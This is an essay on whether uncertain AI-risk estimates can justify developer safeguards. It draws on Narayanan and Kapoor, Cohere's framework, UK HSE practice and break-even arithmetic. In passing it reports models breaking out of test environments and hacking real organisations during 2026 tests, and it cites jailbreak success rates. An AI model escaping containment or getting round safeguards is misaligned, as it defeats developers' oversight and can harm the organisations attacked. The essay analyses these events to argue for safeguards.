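The best-known criticism of probabilities assigned to human extinction by AI is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by past observations, theory or personal judgement. Insurers use past observations when they predict a driver's accidents from those of similar drivers, but no set of past events resembles human extinction by AI. Scientists can use theory to estimate the risk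 of large asteroid impacts by extrapolating from thousands of small ones, but AI risk depends on technology and politics, which nobody can model that way. Narayanan and Kapoor call the AI estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers" because forecasters have only personal judgement to support them.

Estimates of the risk differ widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of predicting other events, put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters said practically zero. The participants had months to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

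Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a track record can show whom to trust. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, and so exaggerates every risk rarer than that. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only about 1% of questions, where the second loses roughly 0.01 on average under a common scoring rule. The expected gap is around 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per question, while luck moves each score by about 0.3. Detecting the gap would take on the order of 100 million questions.

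The calculation is right for such a mixture of questions, but a test of only rare events would work far better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. If 1% were correct, the chance that none of them happened would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Almost certainly none will happen, so 300 questions would be enough to cast serious doubt on the forecaster. The simpler point still holds that skill at judging floods or coups may not carry over to superintelligence.

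Their conclusion is also narrower than the one a developer needs. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using these forecasts to justify costly restrictions, such as limits on releasing open models. They accept that the forecasts may help companies make their own decisions, and they want governments to adopt policies that do some good even if the risk of extinction is negligible. Many of the safeguards that developers lack are of this kind. For example, keeping model weights off laptops protects against ordinary industrial theft, even if AI poses no risk of extinction.

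The same two writers compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), calls AI transformative and expects its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though in their first tests expert reviewers rejected the papers written by AI agents. They favour a broad range of defences and consider society's ability to withstand harm the most neglected of these.

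This is a weak reason for a developer to leave out its own part of the portfolio, but it does support the more modest point that other defences can make a developer's safeguard less valuable. For instance, if every DNA supplier screened its orders well, a chatbot's biology filter would prevent fewer attacks.

### How Cohere excludes risks

Cohere (2025), which sells AI models to businesses and is not one of the leading developers, makes this objection more openly than anyone else. Version 1.0 of its safety framework describes studies of catastrophic risks as "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency", and so limits pre-release checks to risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". The risks it sets aside include help with nuclear and radiological weapons, and models that act on their own or copy themselves. On biological weapons, Cohere complains that researchers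 look only at access to information, which is one of many steps, and do not systematically compare AI models with the internet.

The complaint that studies don't compare AI models with the internet is now out of date, because AISI's study of laboratory protocols made that comparison for leading models. But writing a protocol is also only one step towards causing harm, so the complaint that studies cover just one step still stands.

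Cohere reasonably argues that its customers make some misuse less likely, since employers control what their staff do with the tools. But it does not insist on good statistics for other harms. Its framework rates malware as unlikely in business use but high to very high in severity, and insecure code as medium to high in likelihood. These ratings are informed guesses, which Cohere calls illustrative. Stelling and colleagues still gave Cohere the best score of twelve companies for concentrating on the most severe and probable risks. If a careful guess is good enough for malware, it is hard to see why a company cannot make one for biological weapons.

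The release test is a bigger weakness. Cohere considers a model safe to launch if tests show "no significant regressions" from earlier versions. Suppose each new version is slightly more capable in virology than the last and refuses hateful requests just as reliably. Every version would pass, even if the tenth could help someone make a weapon, because the tests detect only declines on measures the company already uses.

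In the 2025 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, OpenAI and Meta tracked a risk only if it was "measurable" and met other criteria. They did not explain why the risks they left out failed to qualify. Google DeepMind declined to set an acceptable level for the risk that a model works against its makers, because its thresholds for that risk were exploratory. Requiring risks to be measurable creates a bad incentive, because a company can keep a risk off its list by never building a test for it.

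A company can plan for risks even when the science is immature. Meta's newer policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control, including risks that Cohere sets aside.

### Safety rules without a calculation

The first step of the objection is false as a general rule, because inspectors usually compare a firm with good practice instead of doing a calculation. HSE expects firms to meet that standard whatever the specific risk estimates are, and it has proposed numerical limits for only a few categories of risk, mostly involving deaths. HSE explained this in a 2001 document, and in 2025 it wrote that it did not intend to change the principles of its framework for deciding which risks are tolerable.

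One of HSE's examples is Pinner Fair, which brings about 50,000 people into a few streets in north-west London each year. In 1993 HSE staff watched workers set up, run and dismantle the fair. They compared what they saw with codes of practice and similar events, and asked residents and the police for their views. They ranked the dangers, such as workers taking down rides while crowds were still there, on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high". The organisers changed the layout and procedures without needing to know the probability that a ride would fall on someone. A second study a year later found significant improvements.

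A critic who thinks the risks are too uncertain to estimate can still support several of the AI safeguards. Banks require a second signature without calculating the yearly chance of embezzlement, and an AI company can likewise require two people to approve access to its model weights without forecasting the chance of human extinction. Nor does it need such a forecast to check that a supposedly isolated test computer has no internet connection.

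However, this works only if the practice transfers from an industry with a similar hazard. There is no real precedent for waiting 60 days before using a powerful new model to build the next one, or for removing virology from a general-purpose model's training data. For measures like these, someone has to estimate at least roughly how much risk they remove, so the objection still has some force.

### Risks with a record and risks without one

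Some of the dangers grouped under "AI catastrophe" are much easier to estimate than others. Fraud, hacking and theft happen every day, so banks, insurers and the police have figures for them. AI changes how often these crimes succeed, which makes old figures less reliable, but a company can still compare the numbers before and after it adds a safeguard. There is no such record for human extinction. There have been a few biological attacks, but not enough to give a stable rate.

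HSE separates several gaps in knowledge that the objection treats as one, and responds to each differently.

| Gap in knowledge | Example from AI | HSE's response |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse or noisy data | How often jailbreaks succeed | Confidence limits, and a check on which gaps matter most to the result |
| Doubt about the right model of events | How much a chatbot's help raises the chance of a biological attack | Peer review and rival hypotheses; if nobody can test them, expert judgement with controls for bias |
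| Outcomes very sensitive to starting conditions | How a race between developers ends | Acceptance that prediction has limits |
| Ignorance of a factor altogether | A kind of danger nobody has thought of | Advice from many disciplines, and openness to criticism |

The evidence on hacking and other misuse is mostly of the first kind. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, describes a study that collected over 60,000 successful attacks that used specially designed inputs to get round models' safeguards. Developers' own figures show such attacks becoming slightly less successful, but an attacker with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. Some misuse is already common. For example, modified versions of downloadable image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

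The break-ins during OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests in 2026 were accidents rather than misuse, but they leave little doubt that models can hack real organisations.

Evidence on biological weapons is weaker, but the developers acted without waiting for a reliable estimate of the risk. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the safeguards on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make such a weapon. Anthropic has since judged that one of its 2026 models could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training do so.

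Developers have also made progress on deciding when to act. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI developers, acknowledges that thresholds for biological risk are difficult to set but reports an emerging industry consensus on a core threshold. Such a threshold is the level of model capability at which a company does more testing or adds safeguards, so applying it does not require knowing how many terrorists there are.

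The tests do not establish a yearly probability of an attack. A critic who quotes one as though they did is making the mistake that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

### How much risk a safeguard has to remove

The test for reasonable practicability depends on how much one measure would change the probability of catastrophe, not on the total probability. The baseline for a single measure is the company as it is now, with everything it already does. This answers a reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and thought it hopeless to define a baseline for AI risk, because companies make their models controllable anyway in order to sell them.

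Even this smaller quantity may be unknown. A critic can then turn the question round and work out the smallest reduction in risk that would justify the cost. This is the break-even risk reduction:

break-even reduction = C ÷ (D × H),

where C is the yearly cost of the measure, H is the size of the harm and D is the disproportion factor. Suppose a measure costs $100 million a year and the harm is $100 billion. With a disproportion factor of 10, which is only an assumption, the break-even reduction is

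$100 million ÷ (10 × $100 billion) = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

The company should take the measure if it lowers the yearly chance of the harm by at least that much, for example from 3 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. These figures are invented, and others could lead to a different answer.

| Case | Yearly cost | Harm | Disproportion factor | Break-even reduction in the yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
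| Starting example | $100 million | $100 billion | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Ordinary cost-benefit analysis | $100 million | $100 billion | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Much cheaper measure | $5 million | $100 billion | 10 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Much more expensive measure | $1 billion | $100 billion | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Smaller harm | $100 million | $1 billion | 10 | 1 in 100 |

The harms are in line with those developers say they want to prevent. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI used a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. To justify its cost, a $100 million measure has to reduce the probability of a $1 billion harm by a hundred times as much as it would for a $100 billion harm.

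It often helps to split the reduction into the present yearly chance of the harm and the share of that chance that the measure removes. In the starting example, a measure that halves the risk is worth taking if the present chance is at least 1 in 5,000. One that removes only a tenth of the risk is worth taking if the present chance is at least 1 in 1,000. Researchers can sometimes measure the share even when nobody knows the present chance. For instance, they can test how often a filter stops an expert attacker. But a filter that stops 90% of attacks in a test will usually prevent a smaller share of the harm, because some attackers will switch to another model.

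Disagreement about the present chance then matters for some measures and not others. Suppose well-informed people put the yearly chance of a $100 billion harm anywhere from 1 in 50 to 1 in 5,000. With the same factor of 10, a $5 million measure that removes a tenth of the risk is justified at any chance above 1 in 20,000, so everybody in the range should support it. A $1 billion measure that halves the risk is justified only if the chance is at least 1 in 500, so they will disagree about it. Uncertainty is therefore a much better reason for not building an isolated data centre than for leaving out an internal audit.

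A developer that leaves out the $5 million measure is also implicitly relying on an estimate. If it accepts the figures for the harm and the disproportion factor, it has to believe that the measure would lower the yearly chance of that harm by less than 1 in 200,000. It has no grounds for believing this if it thinks the risk can't be estimated.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The method gives absurd answers for extinction. Valuing each of eight billion lives at a deliberately low $1 million puts the harm at $8,000 trillion. Even with a disproportion factor of 1, a measure costing $100 million a year then breaks even if it cuts the annual probability of extinction by 1 in 80 million. The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is roughly 1 in 20,000 a year, so a measure would pass by removing about one part in 4,000 of that risk, a reduction nobody could ever verify.

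Also counting everyone who might be born in the future gives a harm with no clear upper limit, and the break-even reduction shrinks towards zero. Almost any proposal then passes, including contradictory ones such as slowing AI down because it might kill everyone and speeding it up because it might prevent extinction from another cause. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

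Estimates of very small probabilities are unreliable even if the harm is limited. If an analyst calculates that a measure lowers a risk by 1 in 10 million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is badly wrong, the possible error matters more than the result. So a critic should use a large but limited harm, such as $100 billion, and a reduction big enough that evidence could help estimate it. A measure that passes on those terms can be defended without appealing to extinction, while a finding that depends on extinction is very weak.

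A third problem is that safeguards can do harm themselves. When a measure moves risk from some people to others, HSE weighs the added risk against the benefit. Suppose a biology filter costs $100 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of an attack that would do $100 billion of harm by 2 in 10,000. It prevents $20 million of expected harm a year, which a disproportion factor of 10 raises to $200 million, more than the filter costs. But if the filter also slows medical research enough to do $30 million of harm to patients each year, it does more harm than it prevents. The disproportion factor doesn't change this, because it gives safety extra weight against money, and this comparison is between two harms to people.

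This is a serious objection to crude filters and long delays, but a much weaker one to securing model weights, because preventing theft deprives patients of very little.

### Precaution and its limits

Regulators already use the precautionary principle to deal with hazards they cannot calculate. Under a 1992 United Nations version, which HSE quotes, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective preventive measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Regulators have since applied the principle beyond the environment.

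HSE invokes the precautionary principle when two conditions are met. First, there must be good reason, from evidence or a plausible account of cause and effect, to believe that serious harm might occur, even if it is unlikely. That reason can come from a similar activity known to be dangerous, or from a sound theory, tested by other experts if necessary. Second, the uncertainty must be so great that nobody can assess the outcomes confidently enough to continue with an ordinary risk assessment.

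If both conditions hold, HSE constructs credible scenarios, ranging from the most likely bad outcome to the worst possible one, and chooses controls for them. With a chemical that may cause cancer, for example, it can assume that exposure will cause cancer and require very strict controls. It accepts that a thorough search that keeps finding no sign of risk may be evidence that there is none, but it does not treat a lack of evidence alone that way.

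AI-assisted biological attacks probably meet both conditions, given the developers' own test results. So do attacks on computer systems, if the ordinary figures for hacking are too outdated to use. Loss of control is a harder case. The break-outs of 2026 are reason enough for precautions in testing. But the further claim of an extinction risk depends on theories that experts still dispute, and a regulator probably would not accept them alone as good reason.

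The usual reply is that precaution without limits would forbid everything, including the precautions. A new medicine might have an unknown side effect, but banning it might leave people to die of the disease. Narayanan and Kapoor argue similarly that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader replied that writers who think nobody can estimate the risk cannot be confident that a policy would raise it. That is fair, but the reader has no better grounds for saying that the policy would lower it.

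HSE's two conditions answer most of the rejoinder, because they require a reason to expect harm and a scenario that could really happen. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of aliens landing on Earth would not qualify. Cost also matters, because the United Nations version applies only to cost-effective measures. This kind of precaution supports specific safeguards against specific scenarios. It gives much less support to an indefinite halt, because a halt has large costs and could plausibly cause harm itself.

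The *International AI Safety Report 2025* calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on weak evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be unnecessary or useless, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may act too late. A company faces the same choice, but it is more reasonable to expect a company to act early, because it sees its own models months before anyone else and can drop a safeguard that proves useless without repealing a law.

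### Who has to prove it

When neither side can prove its case, the side with the burden of proof loses. In a British prosecution for failing to do what is reasonably practicable, Section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 puts that burden on the accused, much as the mine owner bore it in *Edwards*. According to Hansard, an MP asked the government on 18 February 1975 to move the burden to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, explaining that defendants would already have considered which precautions were practicable, since that was part of their duty. The law firm CMS writes in *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden* that a 2002 Court of Appeal decision appears to have settled conflicting rulings on the section.

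Walker's reason applies rather well to AI developers. They know what their safeguards cost, how their unreleased models behave and which proposals their managers rejected. They also create the risk. *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, a British government guide for the nuclear industry, calls it a key principle of safety and environmental law that those who create risks are responsible for managing them. Even if no harm has happened yet, ONR counts the possibility of harm if it is reasonably foreseeable.

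Narayanan and Kapoor argue that those who want restrictions have to justify their probabilities, because a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This seems right for a law against publishing model weights, which would affect thousands of researchers and small companies that have endangered nobody. It is less convincing when applied to whether a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars should have checked its own test computers.

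The two positions are compatible if the burden of proof depends on who would lose out from a measure. If it would mainly cost the developer money, the burden can pass to the developer once a critic has named the measure and plausibly explained what it would do. If it would deprive patients, researchers or the public of something valuable, the critic should have to show more.

### Uncertainty that a company could reduce

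The objection that the risks are too uncertain is weakest when a developer has not tried to estimate them. Stelling and colleagues studied the frameworks of twelve companies. None of the companies published probability or severity scores for its risk scenarios, set a measurable target for its misuse safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, or proved that its safeguards were sufficient for its own thresholds. Ten did little or nothing to track changes outside the company, such as attackers becoming more skilled. NVIDIA had a formula that multiplied likelihood, severity and observability, which shows that a company can at least attempt a score, but it did not seem to apply the formula to particular scenarios.

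Some of these gaps are excusable, because nobody knows how to calculate the chance of losing control of a future model. But any developer can measure how often known jailbreaks work on its product, how many accounts it closes for attempted misuse and how long its security team takes to respond to an alarm. A developer that does not collect these figures cannot fairly use their absence as a defence.

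Uncertainty about a safeguard is often a reason to test it. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year, and there is an even chance that it prevents $200 million of expected harm or none at all. In ordinary cost-benefit terms, adopting it blindly gains nothing on average, because the expected benefit equals the cost. If a test could show in advance which is true, the company would adopt the safeguard only if it worked, for an average gain of

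½ × ($200 million − $100 million) = $50 million.

The company should be willing to pay up to $50 million for a perfect test and somewhat less for an imperfect one. The test would be worth nothing if the answer were already certain.

A company that keeps its figures secret for security reasons can still show them to an independent auditor. If it shows them to nobody, outsiders have no reason to assume the figures are reassuring. And a company that claims to have "sufficiently minimized" the risk to its weights, as OpenAI did, can hardly argue that nobody can estimate that risk.

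Pressing companies for numbers is risky, because a company that has to publish the probability of catastrophe will probably make one up. It would be more useful for the company to publish what it measured and how, the range of its experts' estimates, and, for each safeguard it rejected, the smallest reduction in risk that would have led it to adopt that safeguard. Outsiders could then argue about the estimates without having to guess what they were.
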